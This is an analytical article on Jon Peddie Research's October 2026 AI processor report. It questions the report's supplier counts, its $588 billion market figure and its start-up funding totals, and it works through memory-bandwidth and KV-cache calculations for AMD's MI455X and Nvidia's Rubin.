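# The Jon Peddie Research AI processor report of October 2026, and how to test its findings

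## What the report says, and the terms needed to read it

Jon Peddie Research (JPR) is a market research and consulting firm in Tiburon, California, that has long counted graphics chips and now also tracks AI processors, the chips (or designs for chips) that run neural networks. On 13 October 2026 it released a 203-page report on the AI processor industry in the third quarter of 2026. A single issue costs $2,500. The public announcement (Jon Peddie Research, 2026) summarises the findings in about a page, and the firm's online store lists the report's contents. Readers who haven't bought the report have only those two documents to judge it by.

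Jon Peddie, president of Jon Peddie Research, told ACM SIGGRAPH's *Member Profile* that he had run the firm since 2001, and a predecessor under his own name from 1985. The catalogue in the firm's *Reports & Subscriptions* covers graphics processors, workstations, design software and gaming hardware, with AI processors as a newer line. Much of this research is counting. For example, the firm's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) put shipments of graphics boards at 11.2 million units. The AI processor report is a looser mixture. Its contents list, in the firm's *AI Processors Quarterly Update Report*, has no entry for method but has 40 entries under company developments, most of them about a single company and one printed twice.

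JPR also advises the industry it measures. According to Jon Peddie Research's *About Us*, Peddie sits on the advisory boards of several companies. David Harold, an analyst who writes for JPR on AI chips, used to market chip designs for Imagination Technologies, one of the suppliers in the October summary. He now helps semiconductor start-ups with marketing and fundraising. Such ties are common in trade research and don't make a finding wrong, but they are a reason to check where each finding came from.

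### The four themes

JPR puts inference first. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Training comes earlier and fits the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to data. JPR argues that inference has become a "rack-scale" problem. A rack-scale system is a cabinet of processors, memory and network links that a supplier designs and sells to work as one machine. Nvidia lists 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 conventional processors in its current one. JPR says new machines from Nvidia, AMD and Google have shifted attention from peak calculating speed to the work a whole rack can sustain. *Rubin makes inference a rack probem*, Peddie's post on Nvidia's launch, contains much the same sentence and uses Nvidia's own performance figures. The largest is a gain of up to tenfold in work per unit of energy, from a test on one of Nvidia's internal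 workloads.

The report's second finding is that memory is "the metric that matters". JPR points to five suppliers that compete on holding and moving data rather than on raw operations per second. It adds that AMD, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave all invested in one unnamed software firm. The firm is evidently Tensormesh, since SiliconANGLE (2026) lists CoreWeave among its backers and Peddie's *Tensormesh turns GPU memory into software* describes its partnership with AMD. The phrase "the metric that matters" comes from the headline of Harold's article on a Spanish chip company, *Semidynamics wants to make memory the metric that matters*. JPR's summary presents that company's pitch as a finding. Semidynamics expects to have its rack on the market around mid-2028.

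JPR's third theme, consolidation and capital markets, covers acquisitions, such as Microchip's purchase of Hailo, as well as stock market listings and funding rounds. An acquisition usually removes an independent supplier, whereas a listing or funding round usually helps one stay independent.

The fourth theme is national supply, or "AI sovereignty". It covers Chinese companies building their own chips, a group of European firms trying to assemble a complete European system, and Fujitsu selling a Japanese processor abroad. After the four themes, JPR comments on chips for robots, phones and other devices, where it sees "physical AI" gaining momentum.

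The announcement's subtitle gives only the first three: "Inference turns into a system, memory sets the pace, and consolidation begins." It awkwardly omits national programmes, which directly affect consolidation because a government can keep a chip company going when customers alone would not.

All three headline findings appeared before this quarter, so the word "begins" is weak evidence of when any of these trends started. *JPR releases Q2'26 AIP Quarterly Update report*, published on GraphicSpeak, a site that JPR runs, already described AI as "a systems problem" and memory bandwidth as a growing constraint. The consolidation finding is older. In January, Wong (2026), in *JPR Releases Q4 2025 AI Processors Market Update*, quoted JPR as saying that the market was entering "a new phase marked by consolidation". JPR then wrote in its first-quarter release that its analysts expected consolidation,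 and its store page for the October report repeats the sentence Wong quoted, with updated numbers.

### One request, from file to reply

An example makes the technical findings easier to judge. Suppose a programmer gives a coding assistant a long source file and asks why one function fails. The assistant runs on a large language model, which handles text in pieces called tokens, often parts of words. We can take realistic sizes from the workload in LMSYS's *Accelerating SGLang HiCache with Netpreme X-Mem™ MPU* (2026), which tests software that serves models to many users. That workload has 1,000 tokens of standing instructions, 20,000 tokens of context (here, the file) and 26 tokens for the question. We also assume a reply of 500 tokens.

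The machine first processes all 21,026 input tokens at once, in a phase called prefill. In each of the model's layers, the processor multiplies the numbers that represent each token by the layer's weights. Because the tokens go through side by side, the processor can fetch a block of weights from memory and use it on thousands of tokens before it needs the next block, so calculation takes up most of the time. In their survey *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google call prefill "often compute bound" for this reason.

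Prefill also creates the KV cache, a store of keys and values. The attention layers (the parts of the model that relate one token to another) compute a key and a value for every token. The model compares later tokens with the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value is the information they receive from it. Every later token needs these keys and values, so the machine stores them instead of recomputing them. The cache's size is proportional to the combined length of the input and output, so a file twice as long needs a cache about twice as large.

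Prefill produces the first token of the reply. The next phase, decode, produces the other 499 one at a time, because each depends on the one before it. For every new token, the processor must fetch the weights again and reread the cache. Over the whole reply, it reads some 10.6 million stored entries from the cache, although the reply is only one forty-second the length of the input. The calculating units spend much of decode waiting for data. A chip in this state is memory-bound, which means that the rate at which data arrives from memory limits its speed, and faster calculating units would not help much.

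Operators can ease this by serving many users together, so that a single fetch of the weights produces a token for each of, say, fifty programmers. But fifty programmers with fifty different files have fifty caches, and the machine has to read them all. The model's design can also help. In a mixture of experts, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks (DeepSeek-V3 has 256), so it needs fewer of the weights. But all the experts must still sit in memory somewhere, and Ma and Patterson count the design as an added burden on inference because it expands both memory and communication.

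In a data centre, most of the data sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, one recent HBM stack holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, while a standard server memory module holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes a second. The HBM stack therefore has about 32 times the bandwidth. Phones can't use HBM, so JPR's memory finding, even if it holds for data centres, does not apply unchanged to the device chips at the end of the summary.

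SRAM is faster still, but it sits on the processor itself and has far less capacity. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq once built chips that relied on SRAM alone. Ma and Patterson report that language models grew too large for these chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), however, describes the Groq chip that Nvidia now sells as dominated by SRAM and without HBM. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia offers that chip as a companion to racks of GPUs that have HBM.

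A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the operator spreads it over many linked chips, which must exchange partial results for every token of the reply. The messages in decode are small and frequent, so the delay on each link can matter more than the amount of data it can carry. Many operators also use disaggregated serving, which means running prefill and decode on separate groups of processors. In our case, the cache for all 21,026 tokens must then cross a network before decode can start.

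Suppose the programmer asks follow-up questions until the conversation reaches the 20 turns of the LMSYS test. A machine that discarded the cache after each reply would put about 425,000 tokens through prefill, not counting its own earlier replies. A machine that kept the cache would put through about 21,500. Tensormesh sells this saving. The serving software in the LMSYS test already kept its caches, so SiliconANGLE overgeneralizes when it presents discarding them as the typical practice. The software still had to spend time copying the caches back to the GPU. Under heavy load, a memory device that shortened the copying raised the speed each user saw by 50% and the system's total output by 30%.

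### Two waits and a rate

The programmer notices two delays. Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and seeing the answer start; it covers any queue, and prefill. Time per output token is the average wait between one token of the answer and the next, and decode governs it. Together they give the whole wait:

total wait = time to first token + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

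Suppose, hypothetically, that the first token takes 2 seconds and each later token takes 20 milliseconds. A 500-token reply then takes 2 + 499 × 0.02 seconds, or about 12 seconds. Doubling the speed of prefill would save at most one second, while doubling the speed of decode would save about five. For a 20-token reply, doubling the speed of prefill would save more, because decode takes less than half a second. A claim that a machine is "faster at inference" therefore means little without the input and output lengths.

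Models that reason before they answer lengthen the wait before the answer appears. If the assistant generates 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the programmer waits a further 40 seconds. This delay looks like slow prefill but comes from decode.

Suppliers prefer to quote tokens per second, but that figure can describe either a single reply or the total across many users. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*, cites an Nvidia figure of 3,400 output tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens. If that is the speed of a single reply, the time per output token is 0.29 milliseconds. If a hundred users share it, each gets 34 tokens per second and waits 29 milliseconds for each one, a hundred times as long.

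Goodput guards against this. It is the highest rate of requests a system can serve while keeping both waits within their limits. Suppose the assistant's operator allows 3 seconds for the first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one. At six requests a second, the rack's waits are 2.8 seconds and 45 milliseconds. At eight, it produces more tokens in total, but the waits grow to 4 seconds and 60 milliseconds. If seven also breaks a limit, goodput is six requests a second. Real waits vary from one request to the next, so an operator would normally require a large share of requests, such as 99 in 100, to stay within the limits.

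### Turning the headline into questions

For a buyer, the important claim in "inference turns into a system" is that comparing chips by peak calculating speed will rank the machines wrongly. The phrase is also trivially true in a weaker sense, because a model too big for one chip needs several. A test of the stronger claim should check whether racks with similar peak speeds differ widely in goodput on the same requests, and whether memory, links and software account for the difference. If peak speed predicted goodput well, the finding would be much less useful to a buyer.

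"Memory sets the pace" can mean two things, which need separate tests. One is that memory limits how fast a chip works. To test this, one would run the same model on hardware with faster memory, then on hardware with faster calculation, and see which shortens the time per output token. The other is that memory limits how many systems the industry can build, which one would test by looking at factory output, delivery times and unfilled orders. Either can be true without the other. Decode would still be memory-bound if HBM were plentiful, and an HBM shortage would delay shipments even of chips whose speed is limited by calculation.

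Easing one of the two limits can also make the other worse. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks for each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 576 for a rack of 72 GPUs. A supply of 576,000 stacks is therefore enough for 1,000 racks. If designers put twelve stacks on each GPU to ease the limit on decode, the same supply would be enough for only about 667.

The examples under JPR's second theme concern chip design, software and investment, so they relate to the first meaning. None of them shows that a lack of memory is holding up production, although "sets the pace" could suggest it. The shortage itself is real, and Ma and Patterson mention both a global shortage of memory and a surge in prices in 2026. Rani Borkar, who runs hardware for Microsoft's cloud, would rather not separate the two meanings. *Memory efficiency becomes AI’s constraint* (Peddie, 2026) reports a speech in which she said that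 others view memory as a supply problem or a component problem, when "in reality, it is a system problem". That may be good advice for someone running a data centre, but it doesn't help in testing JPR's claim, because a shortage of chips and a badly used chip produce different evidence.

Consolidation should mean a lasting fall in the number of independent suppliers or a rise in the market share of the largest. A list of acquisitions establishes neither, because new companies may enter faster than old ones leave. JPR's count rose from 151 suppliers in the second quarter to 154 in the third, and Peddie (2026), in *There are 11 types of AI processors*, put it at 162 by 4 December. The count includes companies that only plan to make a processor, so it could keep rising even as fewer companies made most of the sales. Jon Peddie Research's *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (2026) argues that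 the field has outgrown its customers, which is a reason to expect consolidation later. Determining whether it has started requires data on exits, entries and market shares over several quarters.

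## Checking the report's supplier counts and market value

JPR's quarterly releases are the closest thing the public has to a running record of who makes AI processors and what the business is worth. The October summary gives three figures: 154 suppliers, 295 products and a market of $588 billion. Before relying on a count like this, a reader should find out:

- which companies or products qualify, and who decides
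- what the number measures, since money that buyers have spent is different from money they might spend
- what period it covers
- whether all of this stayed the same from one edition to the next

The last check matters most here because readers may be tempted to treat JPR's editions as a series. A dash in the table means JPR's announcement included no figure.

| Edition | Suppliers | Start-ups | Public companies | Market value |
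|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 115 | 96 | 19 | – |
| Q3 2025 | 137 | 102 | 35 | $387 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 146 | 109 | 37 | $494 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 135 | 99 | 36 | $493 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 151 | – | – | – |
| Q3 2026 | 154 | – | – | $588 billion |

The first row comes from *Jon Peddie Research publishes Q2’25 AI Processors Market Development report* (Peddie, 2025). The second comes from Peddie's *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q3’25 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report*. In *Human Analyst’s Take on the Future of the AI Market*, Wong (2025) dates that edition to October 2025. An edition's label may not match the period it covers. The Q2 2025 edition, published in July 2025, covered the last two months of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

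The fourth-quarter row needed correcting because Wong reported 109 start-ups and 29 established public companies, which makes 138, not 146. In *Is It Make-or-Break Time for AI Processor Startups?*, written for Electronic Design at about the same time, Peddie counted 37 public companies. With the 109 start-ups, that makes 146, so 37 is probably the right number.

### Who counts as a supplier

JPR also counts companies that are only "threatening to make" an AI processor (Peddie, 2025, *121 AI processor companies! Where are they?*), so a start-up with only a plan adds as much to the total as Nvidia. *AMD, Intel, Nvidia expand AI portfolios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that, of the 159 active companies other than those three, 95 had a single entry in JPR's product database and four had none. Computing power is far more concentrated than the count suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only five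 chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

The rule for entry has also changed. According to Peddie, JPR's database at first admitted only processors that were, or contained, a GPU or an NPU. An NPU is a neural processing unit, JPR's name for any processor built around matrix arithmetic, including Google's TPU. Makers of other designs objected, and JPR let them in. The October report has ten families:

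- GPUs and NPUs
- dataflow chips, which pass data along a chain of calculating units arranged to suit the model
- compute-in-memory chips, which calculate inside the memory itself
- neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way nerve cells fire
- analog chips, which calculate with continuous electrical signals instead of digits
- x86, Arm and RISC-V processors, the general-purpose kind that runs ordinary software
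- hybrids

By 4 December JPR had an eleventh, for companies that only license designs.

One chip may fit into two of these families, because some describe a way of calculating, while x86, Arm and RISC-V are instruction sets, the basic commands a processor can carry out. General-purpose processors are the hardest to place. Peddie writes that a regular Arm processor can do the arithmetic "if you aren't in a hurry", but JPR counts it whenever the manufacturer presents it as an AI processor.

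JPR's product count is looser still. It rose 35% in about seven weeks, from 295 in the October summary to 399 on 4 December, while the number of companies rose 5%. In his December article on the three big catalogues, Peddie explains that each database row counts once, and that a row can stand for a product family, a single model, a whole system or old hardware. AMD's MI350 family and the MI355X, which belongs to it, have separate rows. Nvidia's A100 appears twice under slightly different names. If October's count followed the same rules, "295 products" does not mean 295 chips that a buyer could order.

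Readers who care about the chips themselves can more easily check the list in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), which names every accelerator it plots. The survey gathers peak speed and power from research papers, the trade press and company benchmarks. It doesn't count companies, though, and JPR thinks buyers should stop relying on peak speed.

### Why the count fell to 135 and then rose

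JPR's first-quarter release doesn't explain why the number of suppliers fell from 146 to 135, and its second-quarter release, on GraphicSpeak, doesn't explain why it rose to 151. But the published numbers narrow the possible reasons.

Ten of the 11 suppliers lost in the first quarter were start-ups. Acquisitions and failures don't seem to explain all the losses. In his Electronic Design article, Peddie counted 146 standalone companies at the end of 2025 and 21 acquisitions and failures, for a total of 167. The undated sales page for Jon Peddie Research's *AI Processor Tracker Service*, the firm's database, lists 136 active suppliers and 24 inactive ones, typically acquired, for a total of 160. An acquisition or failure should move a company from the first group to the second without changing the total. If the two sources use the same categories, JPR must have removed at least seven companies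 from its list for some other reason, perhaps because it tightened a definition.

The December figures help explain the rise. Peddie then counted 191 companies that had ever entered the market, of which 162 were still operating. Compared with the tracker page, JPR had added a net 31 names, and only five more companies had dropped out. But JPR also reports that the founding of start-ups peaked in 2018 and that the surge of new entrants has slowed, so some of the added names are probably older companies that JPR has only recently found or decided to include.

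Something similar evidently happened in 2025. Between the July and October releases, the number of public companies on the list rose from 19 to 35, and the number of start-ups from 96 to 102. Start-ups going public can't easily explain this, since each one would have reduced the start-up count. It is more likely that JPR was still compiling its list than that 16 established companies decided to make AI processors within three months.

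A change of scope could also raise the count. Peddie, in *Mapping the $387B AI processor landscape*, named 14 makers of computer-vision chips that the 2025 report left out, including BrainChip. The October 2026 summary includes news of BrainChip. If JPR added all 14 between the first and second quarters of 2026, they would account for most of the rise from 135 to 151 suppliers, though none would be new to the industry. JPR has not said that it did this, but readers can't rule it out, so they can't treat the rise as evidence that more suppliers are entering the industry than leaving it.

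### What the $588 billion measures

The October summary "values the market these suppliers are pursuing at $588 billion". A market value like this could be the potential market, a year's sales or a forecast, and these can differ even when all three are correct. Suppose carmakers build ten million cars a year that could each use a $500 AI chip. The potential market is $5 billion a year. If only two million of the cars get the chip, annual sales are $1 billion. If an analyst expects three million to get it next year, the forecast is $1.5 billion.

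JPR's wording suggests that its $588 billion figure is for potential sales. In its tracker database, JPR labels the sheets for market segments TAM (total addressable market), the trade's term for potential sales. Separate sheets list each company's sales, which JPR labels "modeled data". The store page for Jon Peddie Research's *AI Processors Quarterly Update* is less clear. JPR writes there that 154 suppliers are "chasing this $588 billion market", but also that it reports shipments from chip manufacturers to equipment makers, so a customer could easily mistake the $588 billion for the value of shipments.

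The figure also lacks a year, which matters because JPR has switched years before. Jon Peddie Research's *Annual AI Processors Market Development Report* described a $377 billion market and projected that it would reach $494 billion in 2026. The $494 billion in the fourth-quarter edition was therefore a forecast, although the passage that Wong quoted from that edition didn't call it one. It was 28% higher than the $387 billion in the edition three months earlier because JPR had moved on to the next year. If the new $588 billion is also for 2026, JPR has raised its forecast by 19% in two quarters. If it is for 2027, JPR expects growth of 19% for the year, which would be a marked slowdown.

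Peddie also gave a much smaller figure in *Mapping the $85B AI Processor Landscape*, an article for the IEEE Computer Society, where he wrote that the market "is worth $85B today". The article is undated, but its count of 138 companies places it in late 2025, close to the edition that had 137. Much of the text matches his article on the $387 billion market almost word for word, but the market value is less than a quarter the size. His Electronic Design piece gives both the $85 billion figure and a forecast of more than $494 billion for 2026. He doesn't explain the gap in any of the three articles. The $85 billion might be the value of a single quarter, since a quarter of $387 billion is about $97 billion.

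Estimates of actual sales fall in between. TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) put sales of AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and expected $220 billion for the year. TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* put 2024 sales at $142 billion. The research firm Gartner (2026) reported in January that revenue from AI processing chips exceeded $200 billion in 2025, which is consistent with TechInsights' estimate. So $85 billion is far too low for a year's sales. JPR's $377 billion or $387 billion is about $160 billion above TechInsights' $220 billion. JPR also counts chips for phones, PCs, cars and small devices, which would account for part of the difference, but JPR has published nothing that shows how much.

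The same comparison for 2026 makes it hard to read $588 billion as sales. ITPro's *Semiconductor revenue doubles as AI data center build-outs surge* gives Gartner's forecast for all non-memory chips: $718 billion in 2026, up from $589 billion in 2025. Even if AI processors took all of that $129 billion increase, their sales would rise from a little over $200 billion to roughly $330 billion. TechInsights' *5 Expectations for the AI Market in 2026* projected more than $300 billion for data-centre accelerators. If AI processor sales were $588 billion in 2026, they would make up 82% of non-memory chip revenue, leaving $130 billion for every other kind of non-memory chip.

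Including memory would close most of the gap. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that AI data centres would account for 36.5% of the year's $1.6 trillion in chip revenue, or about $580 billion including memory. But Jon Peddie Research (2026) said in January that it excluded memory and sensors from its market sizing because they "inflate the real market value". Unless JPR has changed that rule, $588 billion is better read as the revenue suppliers might compete for than as what they will receive this year.

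JPR's values for the AI processor market are also close to an outside estimate of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, which Peddie quotes in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*. The estimate was $375 billion in 2025, rising to $500 billion in 2026, while JPR's values were $377 billion and $494 billion. This may be a coincidence, but infrastructure spending normally covers buildings, power and cooling as well as chips, and JPR's tracker includes a model of capital spending by the five largest cloud companies. If JPR derived its market values from such spending, a buyer needs to know what it subtracted.

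### Whether ordinary processors are in the total

Both of Peddie's "Mapping" articles left central processors (CPUs) and FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase) out of the market total. He argued that such general-purpose parts are "impossible to differentiate by function", meaning that nobody can tell what share of a server processor's work is AI. The October report lists x86 and Arm CPUs among its ten families, so the $588 billion may now include them.

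The list doesn't prove it, however. JPR's third-quarter 2025 release also listed x86 and Arm CPUs among the suppliers' offerings, although JPR's market total that season excluded them. JPR was evidently using a broader definition for the list of companies than for the market total. The public summary doesn't show whether it still does. Including CPUs could change the total a great deal, because Peddie wrote in Electronic Design that CPUs with vector units, "just about all of them", fit the AI processor category. On that definition, nearly every PC and server processor would qualify.

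JPR has also changed its market segments between editions. The third-quarter edition of 2025 had five, the next had seven, and the first-quarter edition of 2026 had five again. The seven included "Data Center" and "AI Training", which overlap because most training happens in data centres. Anyone comparing one segment across editions should first check that it covers the same machines in each.

### The totals for start-up investment

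JPR's figures for money invested in start-ups have the same trouble, made worse by a starting year that keeps changing.

| Published | Total invested | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | over $13.5 billion | 2006 |
| January 2026 | over $28.5 billion | not stated |
| Q1 2026 edition | over $28.8 billion | 2000 |
| September 2026 | over $31 billion | 2012 |
| December 2026 | over $42 billion | not stated |

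Taken literally, the first two rows mean that investors put $15 billion into these companies in about three months, more than in the previous 19 years. The earlier starting year can't explain the jump, because moving it from 2006 to 2000 adds only six early years of funding, and JPR dates the start of the AI processor era to 2010. JPR most likely found funding rounds it had missed, or added companies that had already raised money.

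The September figure from Jon Peddie Research (JPR) is larger than the previous one even though it covers a shorter period, so at least $2 billion of it must be new or newly found. The total then rose by another $11 billion in about ten weeks. The largest start-up round with a stated amount in the third-quarter report's contents list is €200 million. *Don't get left behind*, an undated sales notice by Blackwood on JPR's site, gives another total of $38 billion for 102 start-ups.

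Subtracting one of these totals from another therefore doesn't show how much investors put in between the two dates. Measuring the trend reliably requires a fixed list of companies, with each funding round assigned to the year it closed. The totals also aren't comparable with the $73.5 billion figure that JPR publicised in August 2025, which added an estimated $60 billion of research spending by 26 public companies to the $13.5 billion for start-ups.

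### What the figures are good for

The supplier list is useful as a directory. JPR interviews the companies' managers and updates its database every week, and someone looking for a low-power camera chip, for example, could find candidates that a general search would miss. The report is also reliable on the broad point that there are many suppliers and most are start-ups. Every edition since July 2025 has included well over 100 companies, and roughly three-quarters or more were start-ups wherever JPR published the split.

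A change in the supplier count between editions is useful only if the reader knows which companies were added or removed. A customer can ask JPR for the lists from two quarters and sort the differences into new companies, older companies that JPR added for the first time, acquisitions and failures, and companies that JPR removed for other reasons. For example, if the rise of 16 in the second quarter consisted of four new companies and 14 older ones added to the list, minus two that failed, the industry would have gained only two suppliers.

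JPR sells its research, and a large market and a crowded field both give customers a reason to buy it. The quarterly series costs $4,000 a year, the annual report $6,000 and the tracker $18,000, and Blackwood's notice compares the market to a train about to leave without the customer. This incentive isn't evidence that JPR inflates its data, and the firm also publishes findings that would discourage investors, including a forecast that only about 25 specialist companies will survive to 2030. The incentive is more relevant to how JPR presents its data, since the page advertising its 2025 report used the $387 billion figure instead of the $85 billion one.

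The definitions are partly behind the same paywall. The annual report has a section on what it excludes, but the contents list of the cheaper quarterly report doesn't list one. A single quarterly issue comes with consultation time, which a buyer could use to ask what year the $588 billion refers to, whether it is potential or actual sales, and whether it includes CPUs and memory.

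## Working out when memory limits a chip

Anyone with a calculator can test part of Jon Peddie Research's claim about memory. In its October summary, the firm writes that AMD's MI455X "leads with 432 GB of HBM4", but it gives no bandwidth for any chip. Bandwidth matters too, because capacity (how much data the memory holds) limits how many users one chip can serve at once, while bandwidth (how much data it delivers each second) limits how quickly each user's reply can appear. The chipmakers publish enough figures to work out both limits.

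### The roofline rule

The calculation starts from arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

Suppose a model stores each weight in one byte. To process one token, the chip fetches each weight, multiplies it by one of the token's numbers and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per byte, an intensity of 2. If the chip processes 100 tokens together, it still fetches each weight once but performs 200 operations with it, so the intensity is 200.

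A chip can't calculate faster than its peak, and it can't calculate with data that hasn't arrived. The roofline rule combines these limits:

attainable speed = the lower of peak arithmetic and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. It reaches the peak at the critical intensity, which is peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. A calculation below the critical intensity is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the rule to compare chips of every kind.

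The table applies the rule to AMD's MI455X and Nvidia's Rubin, using each company's specifications. The peak speeds are for 8-bit numbers. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

| | MI455X | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 capacity | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 20 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Critical intensity | 858 | 911 |

An MI455X that processes one token at a time, at an intensity of 2, can therefore perform at most 46.6 trillion operations a second, or about 0.2% of its peak.

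Nvidia's best-known figure for Rubin, 50 petaflops, is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparse data, which lets the chip skip some of the work. Without that assumption, Nvidia's highest 4-bit figure is 35 petaflops. Nvidia now lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, so older comparisons that use its 22 TB/s target overstate the bandwidth. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach that target and expected early shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s.

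AMD's chip has 50% more memory capacity than Nvidia's Rubin but only 21% more bandwidth, because Nvidia runs each memory stack faster. According to AMD's white paper on the chip's design, it uses 12 stacks of HBM4, which works out to 36 GB and 1.94 TB/s per stack. Rubin has eight stacks of the same capacity, each running at 2.4 TB/s.

### The shortest time per output token

To produce a token, a chip needs time to read the data and time to do the arithmetic. Good software overlaps the two, so the longer one sets the minimum. In decode the reading nearly always takes longer, which gives a simple formula:

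shortest time per output token = bytes read ÷ bandwidth

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a convenient first case because it is dense, meaning it uses every weight for every token. Its 70 billion weights take 140 GB at 16 bits each. An MI455X needs 6 milliseconds to read them, so a single user can get at most 166 tokens a second. A Rubin needs 7.3 milliseconds, for at most 137. Each token also requires 140 billion arithmetic operations, which take the MI455X about 0.03 milliseconds at the 5 petaflops AMD gives for 16-bit numbers. Making the arithmetic units ten times as fast would therefore change almost nothing, but storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the MI455X's reading time to 1.5 milliseconds. Patel and Singh report that such compression reduces accuracy only slightly, which helps to explain its popularity.

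The formula is also useful for checking advertised speeds. Nvidia's figure of 3,400 tokens a second, which Mitchell cited, would mean 0.29 milliseconds per token if it described a single reply. One Rubin can read only 5.6 GB in that time. A single reply could run that fast only if the model read very little per token, several chips shared the reading, or some of the data came from faster memory.

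### How large the KV cache gets

The chip also has to read from each user's KV cache. Patel and Singh's formula for its size, written out in words, is:

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 counts the key and the value. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each comparing tokens in its own way, and the head size is how many numbers one key or value contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it uses 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 327,680 bytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB.

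Designers have reduced nearly every term in this formula. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 key-value heads in each of its 96 layers. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which was longer than it could handle, would have needed a 472 GB cache, more than an MI455X holds. In Llama 3, groups of eight heads share one key-value head. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further in its V2 and V3 models by storing the keys and values of all heads as one joint vector, which removes both the 2 and the number of heads from the formula.

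In the model family that it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. This is compressed attention, and it adds a divisor:

cache size in bytes = layers × numbers per entry × bytes per number × tokens ÷ compression ratio

The smaller model in the family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 43 layers and 512 numbers per entry, according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. At one byte per number and without merging, that would be 22,016 bytes per token.

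The amount of merging varies by layer. In the larger V4-Pro, some layers merge 4 tokens into one entry and others merge 128, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* says the two kinds alternate. If V4-Flash also has about half of each, the formula gives roughly 2,840 bytes per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on a successor released in September, gives 890 bytes for the new model and says this is about a quarter of V4-Flash's figure, which implies about 3,560 for V4-Flash. The formula's result is lower partly because the cache also contains an index, which the model uses to find relevant entries.

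| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.7 MB | 472 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6 KB | 0.36 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB |

V4.1-Flash got its reduction from other terms in the formula. Several layers share one cache, and most of the numbers in it take 4 bits each. Both DeepSeek models also keep a separate cache for the most recent tokens, but its size is capped, so it adds little to the total in a long conversation.

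### A worked example

DeepSeek-V4-Flash suits a full calculation because anyone can download it and DeepSeek has published its dimensions. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Each expert has three grids of 4,096 by 2,048 weights, and each of the 43 layers has 256 experts, so these experts account for 277 billion weights. DeepSeek stores them in 4 bits each and most of the remaining 7 billion in 8 bits. If every 32 of the 4-bit weights also share a one-byte scale factor, the whole model takes about 154 GB and fits on either chip.

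That leaves 278 GB for caches on an MI455X and 134 GB on a Rubin. At 0.356 GB for each conversation of 100,000 tokens, the MI455X has room for 780 conversations and the Rubin for 376. AMD's chip has only 50% more memory but can hold about twice as many conversations, because the weights take up the same 154 GB on both. With conversations of a million tokens, the most the model accepts, the chips can hold 78 and 37. If V4-Flash had a cache as large as Llama 3 70B's, they would hold only eight and four conversations of 100,000 tokens.

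Speed depends on how much of this data the chip reads for each token. For one user, it reads six experts in each layer, or about 3.45 GB, plus 6.5 GB of weights that every token uses. It also reads part of the cache. In the layers that merge four tokens, it scans the index and then reads only the 512 best-matching entries, while in the other layers it reads every entry. With a 4-bit index, these reads total about 0.05 GB, a seventh of the cache. Reading fewer entries saves time, but the unread ones still have to stay in memory because the next token may need them.

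The total is 10 GB. Dividing by bandwidth gives 0.43 milliseconds per token on the MI455X and 0.52 milliseconds on the Rubin.

With more users, the chip reads the common weights once, part of each user's cache, and every expert that at least one user's token needs. If tokens chose their experts at random, the expected share of experts in use would be:

share of experts read = 1 − (250/256)^users

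This is 2% for one user, 21% for ten and 91% for a hundred. The next table gives speeds in tokens per second.

| Users | Data read per step | MI455X, each user | MI455X, total | Rubin, each user | Rubin, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GB | 2,330 | 2,330 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| 10 | 38 GB | 612 | 6,120 | 504 | 5,040 |
| 100 | 145 GB | 161 | 16,100 | 132 | 13,200 |
| 375 | 172 GB | 135 | 50,700 | 111 | 41,800 |
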